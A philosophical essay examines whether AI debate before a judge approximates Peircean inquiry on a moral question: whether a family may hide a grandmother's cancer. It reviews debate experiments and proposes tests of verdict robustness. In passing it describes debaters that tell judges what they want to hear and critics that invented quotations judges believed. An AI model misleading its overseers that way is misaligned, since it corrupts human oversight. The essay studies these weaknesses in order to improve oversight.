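Hackenburg and colleagues' participants heard only one side. In a debate, an opponent could point out false claims, but refuting a claim takes longer than making one, so an opponent facing 22 claims would have to choose which to answer. On a moral question, the opponent would also have to do more than check facts. Suppose the uncle's debater lists 22 accurate figures about fear, appetite and sleep in patients who have just heard bad news. Its opponent could confirm every figure, and the judge would still not have heard why those figures entitle the family to decide for the grandmother.

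## Does an AI debate count as inquiry?

Even if a hospital kept speaking order and flattery from affecting its debates, the family would still need to know whether a debate before a judge is a way to find out if hiding the diagnosis is permissible. On the end-of-inquiry account, that depends on how closely the debate resembles inquiry. Inquiry starts from real doubt, is tested against experience, stays open to anyone with a reason to offer, and never closes a question for good.

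### Doubt on instruction

Peirce thought that nobody could doubt on demand. Misak quotes a 1905 passage in which Peirce asks whether writing on paper that you doubt something counts as doubting it. He called this "paper" doubt. AI debaters come close to a literal case of it, because they dispute an answer when an experimenter types an instruction to do so.

According to the philosopher Susan Haack (1995), Peirce called making a case for a conclusion fixed in advance "sham reasoning", and predicted that if it became common, people would come to see reasoning as "mainly decorative". A system told to defend the uncle's view reasons this way, since it would have defended the niece's view if told to. In the original design for AI debate, the systems choose their own answers, but a system that has learned to win may choose whatever the judge wants to hear.

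Debate's defenders can answer that only the judge needs to be in doubt. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with 19 people, most of them student debaters at New York University. In each debate, two people who had read a science-fiction story defended different answers to a hard question about it, one right and one wrong, assigned at random. The judge hadn't read the story and usually began with no idea which answer was right. The judge could question the debaters but saw only the passages they quoted. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after consulting a single expert, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

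(Michael and colleagues found no such advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time after its debates and 80% of the time after hearing from it alone. It quoted the stories less than people did and often repeated quotations it had already used.)

The judges also had a reason to take their own doubt seriously. After each round a judge said how likely she thought each answer was, and either stopped or paid a small penalty to hear more. Her score was

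score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds she asked for. A judge who stopped at 80% after two extra rounds scored −0.42, and one who said 50% at the start and stopped scored −1. On average, judges do best under this rule by reporting exactly how sure they are and by continuing only while they expect to learn something. But nobody can calculate the score without knowing the right answer. In the grandmother's case the judge's doubt would have to come from caring about the question. The niece has that doubt already, but a paid judge on her fortieth family quarrel of the day may not.

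Debate can also create a doubt that nobody had. Suppose the uncle is certain until a system tells him about a patient who guessed the truth from her drugs, and then he can't stop thinking about her. His doubt is real, even though the system that caused it was only following an instruction.

Assigning sides does more harm when the question is a bad one. The niece made progress when she stopped asking whether her family might hide the news and started asking what patients who found out late resent. Neither debater gains anything by proposing such a change. Designers could let either system propose a better question, which the judge could accept. They could also ask several systems separately for their opinions and stage a debate only when the answers differ. That wouldn't give the systems doubts of their own, but it would give the judge a disagreement that no experimenter had invented.

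### Lawyers without witnesses

Courts in Britain and the United States already rely on advocates who don't have to believe what they argue. Each lawyer tries to win, and the hope is that between them they will bring out the best evidence on both sides. Peirce criticized this adversarial system, and the expanded edition of Haack's *Evidence and Inquiry* discusses his critique.

Michael and colleagues review the standard complaints about adversarial courts. The better lawyer may win regardless of the facts. Prosecutors usually have more money than the defence, as well as help from the police and forensic laboratories. Lawyers can withhold evidence to surprise the other side at trial. Trials are so long and expensive that many defendants accept a plea bargain instead, sometimes against their own interests. Courts in much of continental Europe use an inquisitorial system, in which a neutral magistrate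 investigates the case and presents the evidence.

Some of these complaints matter less for AI. The same model can argue both sides, and a long debate between machines costs little. But the sides can still be unequal. In one experiment on moral dilemmas, models won more often when they defended their own opinions. Michael and colleagues explain that designers can't simply build a neutral magistrate, because that would require an AI system that reliably seeks the truth, which debate is supposed to help produce. They call it an open question whether weighing opposing versions of the facts leads to the truth in the long run.

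An AI debate differs from a trial in two ways. A jury decides whether a defendant did something that a statute already forbids, while the judge in the grandmother's case has to decide what the family may do without any statute to apply. Lawyers also question witnesses, and a court does not treat a lawyer's own account of the events as evidence. In an AI debate, the systems usually supply both the arguments and the testimony. The system that argues for telling the grandmother also reports what patients in her position have felt, and the judge can't call any of those patients as witnesses.

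### Words with nothing behind them

Legg thinks this problem goes deeper than the rules of debate. *Peirce and Generative AI* starts from Peirce's distinction between three kinds of sign. A symbol, such as the word "city", stands for its object by convention. An icon shares its object's structure, as a map does. An index is directly connected to its object, like a pointing finger or the yellow light in the sky that indicates a distant bushfire. Language models learn the associations between words in great detail, which gives them symbols. Legg argues that they have no indices to tie those symbols to particular things, and so nothing in the world can correct them.

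She imagines finding a bright pink beetle and giving it a name. The name means little until other people look for more of these beetles and study them. They might find that the beetles mate at dusk, and later that they don't mate on cloudy nights. The investigators have to revise their beliefs because the beetles don't behave as they expected. A model that has only read about the species can repeat every revision but can't observe the behavior that prompted it.

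Legg also argues that models lack icons, by which she mainly means the structure of logic. Her example is an exchange in which ChatGPT said that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies. That was in 2023, and this part of her argument is weaker now. During 2026 AI systems solved well-known open problems in mathematics, and many of the solutions can be verified by a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, however eloquent the proof is. For a system doing mathematics, the checker supplies the kind of compulsion that Peirce's mathematician met when she found that her fraction could not exist.

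A proof checker could also help with the grandmother's case, but only a little. It could confirm that if deceiving a dying woman about her illness is wrong, and calling a tumour a lump deceives her, then calling it a lump is wrong. But the uncle can accept this inference and still reject the first premise.

So Legg's point about indices is the one that matters for moral debate, and designers can address it. Michael and colleagues had software highlight each verbatim quotation, so the judge knew the debater hadn't made it up. They suggest that systems debating computer programs should be able to run them, and that systems debating unsettled scientific questions might propose experiments for the judge to carry out. A moral debate could use testimony, records and thought experiments in a similar way.

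Testimony is the most promising option because people rely on it too. Nobody in the grandmother's family has died of cancer, and what they know about it comes from others. But if a system quotes a particular woman whom the judge can call, she can say that it has misunderstood her. A summary such as "many patients report feeling betrayed" gives the judge nobody to ask. This matters because critics in one training experiment invented quotations that their judge often believed. If the systems may bring in only witnesses whom the judge can question, the debate gains much of what Legg says it lacks.

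Records are less flexible but harder to influence. A relative's diary may record that the grandmother said ten years ago that she would want to know, and the entry will be the same whichever system reads it. Records usually don't settle how much an old remark should count now.

Thought experiments need no outside evidence. A system can tell the uncle to imagine his own sons keeping such a secret from him, but he has to supply the experience, so the experiment works only with a judge who can be surprised. A language model acting as judge may write "I would be angry" because people usually write that at that point.

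In *Can AI do philosophy?*, written as a visiting scholar at Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog allows that a system without pleasure or pain might not be able to see that pain is bad. One reply is that AI systems pick up human intuitions from human writing, and another is that people could build conscious systems to do the moral thinking. The first is true, but it limits the systems to intuitions that people have already written down. The second would mean creating beings that can suffer in order to consult them, which would need a moral argument of its own.

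Bentham's Bulldog also expects AI to make quick progress in philosophy because most philosophy needs no experiments. This may be right about logic puzzles, but it is less plausible in the grandmother's case, because the family's best reason to reconsider may be something a patient tells them next month.

### When a contradiction isn't a mistake

Even without new evidence, debate can catch people contradicting themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described the truth as a web in which all true things connect, while lies are "kind of disconnected". *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) examines this idea using the example of a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. However carefully they have prepared, their story is likely to eventually contradict something she has established beyond question, and she can then reconsider everything else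 they told her.

Suppose a family is hiding a grandmother's cancer from her, and her drip is chemotherapy. It is then true that either she has cancer or the drip is not chemotherapy. Anyone who accepts that sentence but denies that she has cancer must also deny that the drip is chemotherapy. Her relatives therefore have to invent another purpose for the drip, and then another cause for her hair loss, and each invention gives her one more thing to check. The assumption behind AI debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, depends on falsehoods spreading in this way.

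Queloz doubts that moral truths fit together in this way. He draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who held that there are many distinct values, which often conflict and can't be measured on a common scale. If two of your beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false, and you lose confidence in both until you find out which. But the family can believe that they ought to be honest with the grandmother and also that they ought to spare her fear. If they discover that they can't do both, they need not give up either belief. They have to judge which matters more here, and they will regret not doing the other because they still believe they ought to.

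Suppose the niece's debater admits that the news will frighten the grandmother and that this is a real reason not to tell her. The uncle's debater replies that this concedes the case. A judge trained on questions with answer keys may mistake the admission for an inconsistency, when it only describes the situation accurately. The uncle's debater considers only the grandmother's fear and so has the tidier argument. Judges who penalize every tension in a case will tend to reward the side that has left something out.

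Consistency is still useful even if Queloz is right. "Honesty is a reason to tell her" and "kindness is a reason not to" can both be true, but "the family may hide it, all things considered" and "they may not" can't, so a debater who asserts both of the latter has made a mistake. Debaters can also contradict themselves in ordinary ways. If the uncle says that his mother has chosen not to ask and also that she suspects nothing, his opponent can point out that she couldn't have chosen not to ask about something she didn't suspect.

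Debate about morality loses an advantage of other subjects, where known truths help establish further ones. Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Suppose a three-by-three grid contains one x, and you know it is not in the top row, the bottom row, the middle column or the right-hand square of the middle row. You can deduce that it is not in the right-hand column. Moral judgments support such inferences much less well. A judge who knows that honesty mattered more than fear for the last patient can't simply deduce that it matters more for this one. A debater who exposes one false claim about the grandmother may therefore leave the rest of the opponent's case intact.

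A better verdict in such cases would record what the losing side was right about. If the family tells the grandmother, the uncle's reason for silence is still a reason for somebody to stay with her that night. If they don't, they may owe her something else for the three months she lived without the truth, though it's hard to say how they would make it up to her.

### One judge and two copies

Peirce wrote in 1868 that the idea of reality involves a community without definite limits. A typical AI debate has only one judge and two debaters, and the debaters are often copies of the same model.

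The defence is that the copies have learned from a very large community. Models train on the writing of more people than any family could consult, including doctors, nurses, patients and the bereaved, from many countries and several centuries. Two copies of one model might easily bring up more considerations than all the relatives in Jiangsu, who listened mainly to an uncle.

But this community includes only people who wrote things down. It has few elderly villagers, and no patients who died without finding out. It also excludes anyone who wrote after the developers collected the text, whereas Peirce's community includes people not yet born. Legg discusses a further danger, model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output produce increasingly garbled text. Something similar could happen to moral argument. If people come to write about dying with the help of AI debaters, the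 next debaters will learn partly from their predecessors' arguments, and the number of independent voices will fall while the amount of text grows.

Peirce's remarks on reasoning suggest another reason to want many voices. Legg quotes his advice that philosophy should form a cable "whose fibres may be ever so slender", provided they are numerous and closely connected, rather than a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. The game that Irving and colleagues designed treats an argument as a chain, which suits a count of prime numbers. The niece's case is more like a cable, because it includes what patients say, what her grandmother once said at a funeral and what she might do with three months. If the niece's opponent refutes one of these points, the others still support her case.

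Michael and colleagues used rules that better suit an argument supported by several reasons together. Their judges considered the whole transcript and did not have to vote against a debater they caught lying. In a moral debate, these rules would let a judge reject one of the niece's reasons and still find the rest sufficient. Debaters would also risk less by trying a bad argument.

When copies of an AI system have talked to each other, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion, because their views are not independent. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training many different systems and trusting them where they converge. He also describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to build systems that reason in different ways, some giving more weight to intuition and others to simplicity. People would find out which did best on questions with checkable answers, then ask those systems about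 philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best way of reasoning about checkable questions may not be the best for ethics, and that careful reasoning may only make a system's beliefs consistent, leaving it in error if it began with the wrong ones.

Using different systems is an easy improvement, but the community is open only if people from outside can join in. A hospital could publish the transcripts of debates about its policy and require the systems to answer any reason that a patient, a relative or a nurse sends in. Many of the submissions would be repetitive or rude, but one might come from somebody whose experience neither system had read about.

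### Who may reopen the case

A debate usually ends because the judge decides or the systems run out of turns. Ending early does measurable harm. In a third of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing her mind, so no one could reply to the argument that had persuaded her. Michael and colleagues recommend that debaters always argue as if another turn might follow, because this makes it risky to make a claim that one more reply would refute.

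Another proposal, "market making", which Evan Hubinger suggested in 2020, uses a model as the judge. The model learns to predict what a human judge would believe after seeing all possible arguments in turn, while another system learns to produce whatever argument will most change that prediction. This resembles Peirce's endless inquiry, but it predicts only where one kind of human judge would end up, and only from arguments. If the uncle were the human judge, the model might correctly predict that he would never change his mind.

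Defenders of debate can reply that nobody has to treat a verdict as final. William James wrote that there can be no final truth in ethics "until the last man has had his experience and said his say", and running a debate again costs almost nothing. This is an advantage over courts, where an appeal may take years. But developers can make a verdict hard to undo by using it to train a model. The training makes the losing system a little less likely to repeat its argument, and after enough training the argument may disappear from debates. Keeping older versions of the systems and having them debate newer ones would make it easier to notice when this happens.

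Families and hospitals can also make a verdict final by deferring to it. The niece reasonably takes the oncologist's word about the tumour because other doctors can read the same scan and anyone can check oncologists' record. No debating system has a record like that on moral questions, so her relatives would do better to treat a system's verdict as a summary of reasons and ask whether those reasons persuade them.

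Deference becomes what Peirce called the method of authority when people treat a verdict as final whatever the reasons for it. One sign is that the relatives can repeat the verdict but can't say what persuaded the judge. Another is that they answer a new objection from the niece by saying the system has already decided. They would then be treating the system as they used to treat the uncle, and Misak's objection to letting an astrologer decide how to treat other people would apply to them too.

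Queloz thinks people have to do more of the deliberating themselves where values conflict. His later article *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* replies to Muriel Leuenberger, who argues that the personal nature of such deliberation counts against building personalised AI moral advisers. Whoever is right about that, a machine can't regret anything on behalf of the grandmother's family.

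### The search for defeaters

The strongest case for counting AI debate as inquiry is that it is an organised search for defeaters, the reasons against a belief. A true belief has to survive all of them, and people are bad at looking for reasons against their own beliefs. The uncle won't look for them, and his brother, who is paying for the treatment, doesn't want to. A debating system is given that job and rewarded for doing it well. It can do this without doubting anything or caring about the grandmother, just as a surveyor can find the cracks in a house without caring about the client.

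A debate can miss objections to assumptions that both systems share, because each system looks only for reasons that hurt its opponent. Suppose both assume that the decision belongs to the family. The strongest objection may be that it belongs to the grandmother, and that her relatives should never have heard the diagnosis before she did. The system defending the family's right to speak for her has no reason to raise this objection. Neither does the system arguing that they should tell her, if it can win without it. A third system, instructed to attack whatever the other two agreed on, would find some of these objections.

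Misak describes three stages in Peirce's account of inquiry. In abduction, someone meets a surprising fact and guesses at an explanation. In deduction, she works out what else would follow if the guess were right. In induction, she tests those consequences against experience. Debate is best at deduction. An opponent can quickly show the uncle that his principle would also let his own sons lie to him. Debate can also help with abduction, because systems that have read widely will suggest explanations of the grandmother's silence that the family had not thought of. It does almost none of the induction, since somebody still has to talk to the patients, live by an answer and notice what goes wrong.

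Inquiry also has to start with someone being surprised. The niece began to wonder about the secret when her grandmother asked why everyone had come to visit at once and nobody answered.

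## What would have to hold for a debate verdict to approximate the end of inquiry?

Suppose a hospital stages a debate on the niece's question, and the judge decides that the family may not hide the diagnosis. On the end-of-inquiry account, that verdict is true only if it is indefeasible, meaning that no further reasons would overturn it. We know only that it survived the reasons two AI systems came up with, in one order, before one judge. Six conditions would narrow the gap between surviving one debate and being indefeasible, and the hospital could test each one.

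| Condition | Why indefeasibility requires it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has searched thoroughly for defeaters | A single defeater is enough to sink the verdict | Set new and stronger challengers on the verdict |
| The verdict is stable | It has to survive inquiry of any length | Continue the debate after the judge has decided |
| Order, protocol and the judge's starting view make no difference | The reasons are the same whichever comes first | Start again from the beginning with these things changed |
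| Reasons and experience cause the agreement | People also agree out of deference or fatigue | Take out a reason, or change only the wording, and see what moves the judge |
| New experience can reopen the question | Inquiry includes what nobody has yet lived through | Bring in new testimony |
| The debaters have not already shaped the judges | Somebody has to be able to recognise a defeater | Compare judges who rely on such systems with judges who don't |

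Passing all six tests makes it more reasonable to believe that a verdict would last. It doesn't guarantee that the verdict is true, and a verdict that fails a test may still be true, since a careless debate can reach the right answer by luck. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how much passing should raise our confidence that the verdict would last.

### What a record of survival is worth

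Suppose that each new challenge has the same chance p of overturning the verdict, that nobody knows p, and that every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. To find the chance that the verdict survives n challenges, imagine that each challenge draws a random number between 0 and 1 and succeeds if the number is below p. The verdict survives only if p is lower than all n numbers. Counting p, there are n + 1 random numbers, and each is as likely as any other to be the lowest, so the chance is 1/(n + 1). The chance that a verdict with n survivals behind it will survive m more is therefore

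(1/(n + m + 1)) ÷ (1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After nine survivals, the verdict has a 91% chance of surviving a tenth challenge, a 50% chance of surviving ten more and a 1% chance of surviving 990 more. The chance tends to 0 as the number of further challenges grows. Someone who reasons this way can be confident that the verdict will survive the next challenge and still be sure that it will fall one day. Her certainty comes from treating all values of p as equally likely, not from the record. An indefeasible verdict has a p of exactly 0, and her assumption gives that single value zero probability.

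To leave room for indefeasible verdicts, she has to suppose that some share q of verdicts like this one are indefeasible, and that only the others have an unknown p. An indefeasible verdict always survives n challenges, and the others do so with a chance of 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' rule, which says how to update a probability on new evidence, the chance that a verdict with n survivals is indefeasible is

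q / (q + (1 − q)/(n + 1))

| Prior share q | After 1 survival | After 9 survivals | After 99 survivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 9% | 50% |

In effect, q puts a number on Peirce's regulative hope. Someone who thinks that moral questions have no answers will set q at 0, and then no debate record, however long, will change her mind. Someone who starts with a small q above 0 can end up very confident, but she has to set q on other grounds, because the debates don't reveal its value.

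The figures also depend on defeaters being fairly easy to find. Suppose that for most defeasible verdicts p is only 1%, perhaps because the one person with the decisive story lives far away. More than nine in ten of those verdicts would then survive nine challenges, and for q = 0.5 the 91% would drop to 52%. Judges' mistakes also lower the 91%. If judges wrongly throw out an indefeasible verdict in one challenge out of ten, it has only a 39% chance of surviving nine challenges, and the 91% becomes 79%. Because judges can make this mistake, a verdict that has been overturned once deserves another hearing.

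Running the same debate a thousand times overnight would give the hospital little new evidence, because the calculation applies only if each challenge is a new chance for a defeater to turn up. If the decisive objection comes from patients who guessed the truth from their drugs, and the model has never read such a story, it will fail to raise the objection in all thousand debates, however differently it words its arguments. Surviving nine near-copies of a challenge is little more evidence than surviving one, so the correct figures are close to 67% and 18%, not 91% and 53%. A challenge from a hospice nurse who has read none of the transcripts would count as a new one.

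### How hard anyone tried

A verdict may also survive because its challengers were weak. The student debaters whom Michael and colleagues recruited could read the whole story. Even so, in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater defending the correct answer had failed to make good use of evidence in the story. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument. Judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. As a simple remedy for hasty verdicts, Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the opening round and after any change of mind. They didn't test ethical questions, or judges who already had strong opinions.

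Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, propose measuring how much effort it takes to defeat a position. They give the challenger more computing power or skill than the defender and run many debates, because luck may decide any one of them. A position's defensibility is the smallest advantage with which a challenger reliably wins:

δ(A) = the smallest d such that a challenger with d times the defender's power beats a defender of A

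δ is the power a challenger needs to defeat a position, as a multiple of the defender's power. A δ of 10 means the challenger needs ten times as much, and a δ of 0.1 means a tenth is enough. Bricman and colleagues suggest that the case for slavery took long effort to refute but was still easier to defeat than the view that replaced it. δ is more informative than a count of the challenges a position has survived, because withstanding a much stronger opponent is a harder test.

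But defensibility measures the strength of the reasons only if the judge responds to reasons. Bricman and colleagues' judge was a program that scored debates by how the statements supported or contradicted each other. On 35 debates, it agreed with the majority of three human readers 54% of the time, which is close to chance. A method that drew on formal theories of argument agreed 80% of the time, but a person had to tell it which considerations outweigh which. In the grandmother's case, a person would have to tell it whether honesty outweighs fear, which is what the uncle and niece are arguing about.

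Bricman and colleagues also ask what would follow if a machine could search for objections without limits on time or computing power. They would count a claim as true if and only if no coherent challenge to it exists. A true claim plausibly has no such challenge, because a challenge that nobody can answer is a reason to think the claim false. Misak's one-way account of truth leaves out the converse, that a claim with no coherent challenge is true. With a few further assumptions, Bricman and colleagues show that this converse amounts to Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, which holds that there is a reason for everything. They argue that people can't seriously doubt this principle, but admit they have not proved it. If it is false, the machine could search everywhere, find no coherent challenge to a false claim and count it as true.

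Bricman and colleagues also see more ordinary obstacles. A search that stops early may miss a challenge, and some debates might never end. Debaters with no access to the world could invent a whole universe in support of a falsehood. The researchers therefore expect people to use such a machine to explore arguments rather than settle them.

### Questions a verdict has to withstand

Extending a debate proves little if the extra rounds only repeat the same points. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, offers a better idea of what an extension should contain. A judgment is in "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek word for questioning) if the person would still hold it after considering any further questions from an appropriate range. His example is a hungry person in a hurry who would normally order fish and vegetables. The delivery app shows her what is most popular today,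 and she orders that for fear of missing out. She would change her mind if she considered a few questions about what she wants from dinner. Like indefeasibility, this equilibrium concerns what would happen, so a judgment can have it even if nobody has asked any questions yet.

The range of questions has to have limits. A physicist doesn't need to show that no demon is deceiving her, and someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't need to ask whether a better dinner is going on elsewhere. Koralus thinks nobody can fix the range once and for all, but he points out that people who disagree about the answers often agree about the questions. Philosophers routinely recognise good work that reaches conclusions they reject, because it deals with the issues it should. So before the debate, the uncle and the niece could write a list of questions together, including whether he would want his own sons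 to keep such a secret and what his mother would do with three months. The judge would not decide until both systems had answered every question on the list.

Indefeasibility requires more, because a question that seems irrelevant today may turn out to be a defeater. Some of the Chicago doctors who in 1961 preferred not to tell patients they had cancer might have thought it irrelevant to ask whether patients minded.

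Koralus also accepts that a philosophy tutor and her student may both reach equilibrium while holding different views. This doesn't trouble him, since he aims to help people keep their judgments their own. But it is a serious problem for a Peircean, because two conflicting verdicts can't both be true.

### Settling without converging

Pólya's urn is a simple model of how separate inquiries can each settle, but on different answers. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. Suppose a red ball stands for a patient who was glad not to know, and a blue one for a patient who felt betrayed. The draws then represent a family asking each patient to introduce it to someone else, who will probably feel the same way.

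The share of red balls settles in every run. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a single draw can't move the share by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But different runs settle at different shares, and with these starting balls every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Two runs end up 33 points apart on average, and 56% of pairs end up more than 25 points apart. Someone watching one run would see the verdict become steadier with each patient and could easily mistake that for convergence.

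Watching more closely wouldn't help her. A second urn might have a fixed share of red balls, chosen at random beforehand, with each ball simply put back after the draw. Draws from this urn measure a share that was there all along, yet any sequence of colours is exactly as likely to come from it as from Pólya's urn, so no study of a single sequence can tell the two apart. After nine blue balls in a row, for example, the chance of a tenth is 10/11 in both, the same 91% as for a verdict with nine survivals.

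Repeating the process can show whether the result depends on how it began. A second run with the fixed urn will settle at the same share as the first, while a second run with Pólya's urn will almost certainly settle at a different one. The hospital therefore needs several independent debates, with different first speakers and first witnesses, and no debater or judge should see the transcripts of the others. If early arguments trap people, as Wei Dai fears they do in philosophy, the debates should reach different verdicts.

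They may also end in the same place only because they started in the same place. If every run of Pólya's urn starts with 30 red balls and 10 blue ones, about two runs in three will settle within seven percentage points of 75% red. Debaters and judges who have learned from the same text are like urns with the same starting mix, and their agreement may reflect only what they learned from that text. The hospital should therefore choose some judges who start on the uncle's side and some who start on the niece's, so that if both groups reach the same verdict, their starting views can't explain it.

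### The same answer from different perspectives

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) treats this kind of agreement as the mark of truth. Lopez-Paz criticizes the practice of training language models to produce whatever is probable. If somebody filled the training text with the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin", a model would learn to assign it a high probability. People know that the answer is Paris because newspapers, teachers, encyclopedias and friends all give it. Lopez-Paz draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that an objective fact is one that stays the same under every admissible change of perspective.

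He sketches a way of testing a model's answers for this. The user asks the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors might change the answer. The model then answers under each one and says what all its answers have in common. In a medical case, it might consider a patient's symptoms as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist would. This differs from a majority vote, which would pick the most popular answer. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.

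In the grandmother's case, the perspectives might include an eldest son, a hospice nurse, a patient who found out late and a patient who never wanted to know. They might all agree that nobody should leave her to be frightened alone, and that somebody should find out how much she wants to hear. They might well disagree about whether the family may stay silent. Lopez-Paz warns that consulting too many perspectives may leave an empty answer, and advice that nobody could object to is nearly empty.

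The hospital also has to choose the perspectives. If it includes a man who thinks that old women's wishes don't matter, hardly any verdict about the grandmother will stay the same. If it excludes him, it has already made a moral judgment, much as Putnam would have had to make one to say which conditions are ideal. Lopez-Paz grants that nobody can list the right perspectives in advance, and he is not writing about ethics. A Peircean can avoid this problem by treating each perspective as a source of challenges rather than a vote. The verdict then fails if the man gives good reasons against it, but not merely because he disagrees.

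Lopez-Paz also points out that one model answering in many voices doesn't provide many independent sources. The exercise can reveal that an answer depends on how someone asks the question, but it can't reveal a mistake that runs through all of the model's training text. To find such a mistake, he recommends using other models, outside documents or experiments in the world.

### What moved the judge

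Judges may agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the argument. Lopez-Paz retells a well-known example in which an image-recognition program learned to tell cows from camels using photographs where most of the cows stood on grass and most of the camels on sand. It did well on similar new pictures but got every cow on a beach wrong, because it had been relying on the background. In a debate about the grandmother, judges might rely on vocabulary in the same way and favour whichever side talks about rights and dignity, which will usually be the niece's.

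The hospital can test whether the judges are responding to the reasons by rewriting the debate so that the uncle's side uses the language of rights and the niece's the language of kindness, without changing any of the reasons. If the verdict switches sides with the vocabulary, the judges were responding to the wording. The hospital can also remove the reason a judge gives for her verdict. Suppose she cites the patients who guessed the truth from their drugs. If other judges who never hear about those patients are just as sure of the verdict, that testimony probably didn't decide it. (If several reasons are each sufficient, the experimenters would have to remove them in combination.) The judge's own explanation is weaker evidence, at least if she is a language model, because models often change their answers before they write down any reasoning.

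A similar experiment can test whether new experience could reopen the question. Some judges would hear from a new patient who regrets having been told, and others from an equally moving patient who complains about the food. The verdict passes if only the first patient's testimony can change it, even if it ends up unchanged. If neither patient can change it, the verdict is closed to new experience, and if both can, the judges are responding to emotion.

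If the hospital adopts silence as its policy, patients who never find out can't complain, so the hospital loses much of the experience that could overturn the verdict. The verdict might still be right, but the hospital would have to look harder for evidence against it, for instance by asking bereaved relatives years later whether they would do the same again.

### Judges who learned from the debaters

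All of these tests rely on judges who can recognise a good objection. Koralus argues that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. If AI systems help with most of those decisions, they may shape the standards by which people judge, including how people decide whether to rely on the systems. Judges who have learned from the debaters what counts as a good reason will tend to find the debaters' reasons good.

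Comparing heavy users with people who avoid such systems would not settle much, because the two groups differ in other ways. The hospital could choose at random which nurses use the systems for a year, then ask all of them to judge the same debates. If the groups reached different verdicts, the users might simply have learned something. A more revealing test would give both groups a strong objection that the systems never raise, such as that the family should not have heard the diagnosis before the grandmother did. If the users were slower to recognize its strength, they would have lost some of the ability that a judge most needs.

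Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, simulated a loop of this kind, using language models to stand in for people of the past. They trained two models for each of nine centuries on texts from 1221 to 2022. In one of their tasks, an AI system learns its values from a century's model, and that model then learns from the system's output. Qiu and colleagues compare how values change in the simulation with how they changed in history. They worry that AI systems will reinforce present-day moral mistakes and so make them permanent.

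### Testing against the past

ProgressGym also includes a back-test, which tries a forecasting method on events that have already happened. An AI system learns from the values of successive centuries, and its score rises as its values come closer to those of later ones. Qiu and colleagues compare values on 19 dimensions, such as which moral rule a model prefers when two conflict, using 5,104 questions. The simplest way of extrapolating from the past never scored best, because either keeping up with the current century or a more sophisticated extrapolation always scored higher. They describe these results as exploratory.

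Developers could test debate in the same way, by giving the debaters only what people knew in 1700 and checking whether the verdict goes against slavery. Such a test would be hard to defend against the charge of circularity. Qiu and colleagues say that they make no assumptions in advance about the direction of moral progress, yet they score a century's values as progress because they came later. A system that learned from the eighteenth century and predicted the racial theories of the nineteenth would get a higher score for doing so.

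The models are also weak stand-ins for people of the past. Qiu and colleagues built them by further training Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so even the thirteenth-century model was exposed to some later ideas. They acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent and that the historical texts come from few cultures.

The same problem would affect a back-test on cancer diagnoses. Suppose debaters who know only what doctors knew in 1961 reach the verdict that doctors should tell patients their diagnosis. This would be interesting because it would mean that the reasons for the later change were already available. But counting it as a success assumes that the later doctors were right, and the uncle could fairly object that this builds the niece's view into the test.

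A better back-test would check forecasts of which verdicts will last, rather than moral answers. Researchers could stage debates on many old questions, run the six tests on each verdict, and see whether people later overturned the verdicts that passed less often than the others. This wouldn't require assuming that later views are better. Historians would still have to separate the views that people gave up for good reasons from those they gave up under pressure or because fashions changed, and they would sometimes disagree. The uncle and the niece might argue about whether doctors changed their minds because they listened to patients or because they feared lawsuits. But they could consult letters and court records, and people who disagree about ethics can sometimes agree about what happened in the past. The researchers would also need debaters that don't know how history turned out, which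 is difficult because most models were trained on text about it.

### The tests and the grandmother

Two verdicts matter to the family: they must not keep calling it a lump if she asks what it is, and they must not stay silent even though she hasn't asked. Suppose both verdicts survive nine independent challenges. If the niece has more hope that the question about lying has an answer, she might set q at 0.5 for the first verdict and 0.1 for the second. She would then be 91% confident in the first and 53% confident in the second.

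Suppose the hospital reruns the debates several times with new judges and witnesses. The verdict against lying is the same every time, whichever side the judges began on, but the verdict about silence depends on whether the first witness felt betrayed or was glad not to know. The 53% can't be relied on, because it came from one run of what looks like Pólya's urn. The hospital should report that its debates haven't settled whether the family may stay silent, and pass on the best reasons from both sides.

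These results are invented, but the second is plausible. In experiments on everyday moral disputes, changing which model spoke first changed many verdicts.

Restarting a debate takes minutes, but finding patients and bereaved relatives and questioning them carefully takes months, and the grandmother has only about three months left. The hospital could instead test verdicts on general policies before any family needs one. The relatives would then start from a policy with a known record and add what only they know, such as the sister she means to make up with. Anything they add could be the new experience that reopens the question for her.

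The relatives would also have to say whether she has asked about her health. If she was doing so when she asked why everyone had come to visit, the family now faces the question about lying, on which the verdict did not change. The debaters didn't hear her ask, and the people who did have a motive to remember it as small talk.
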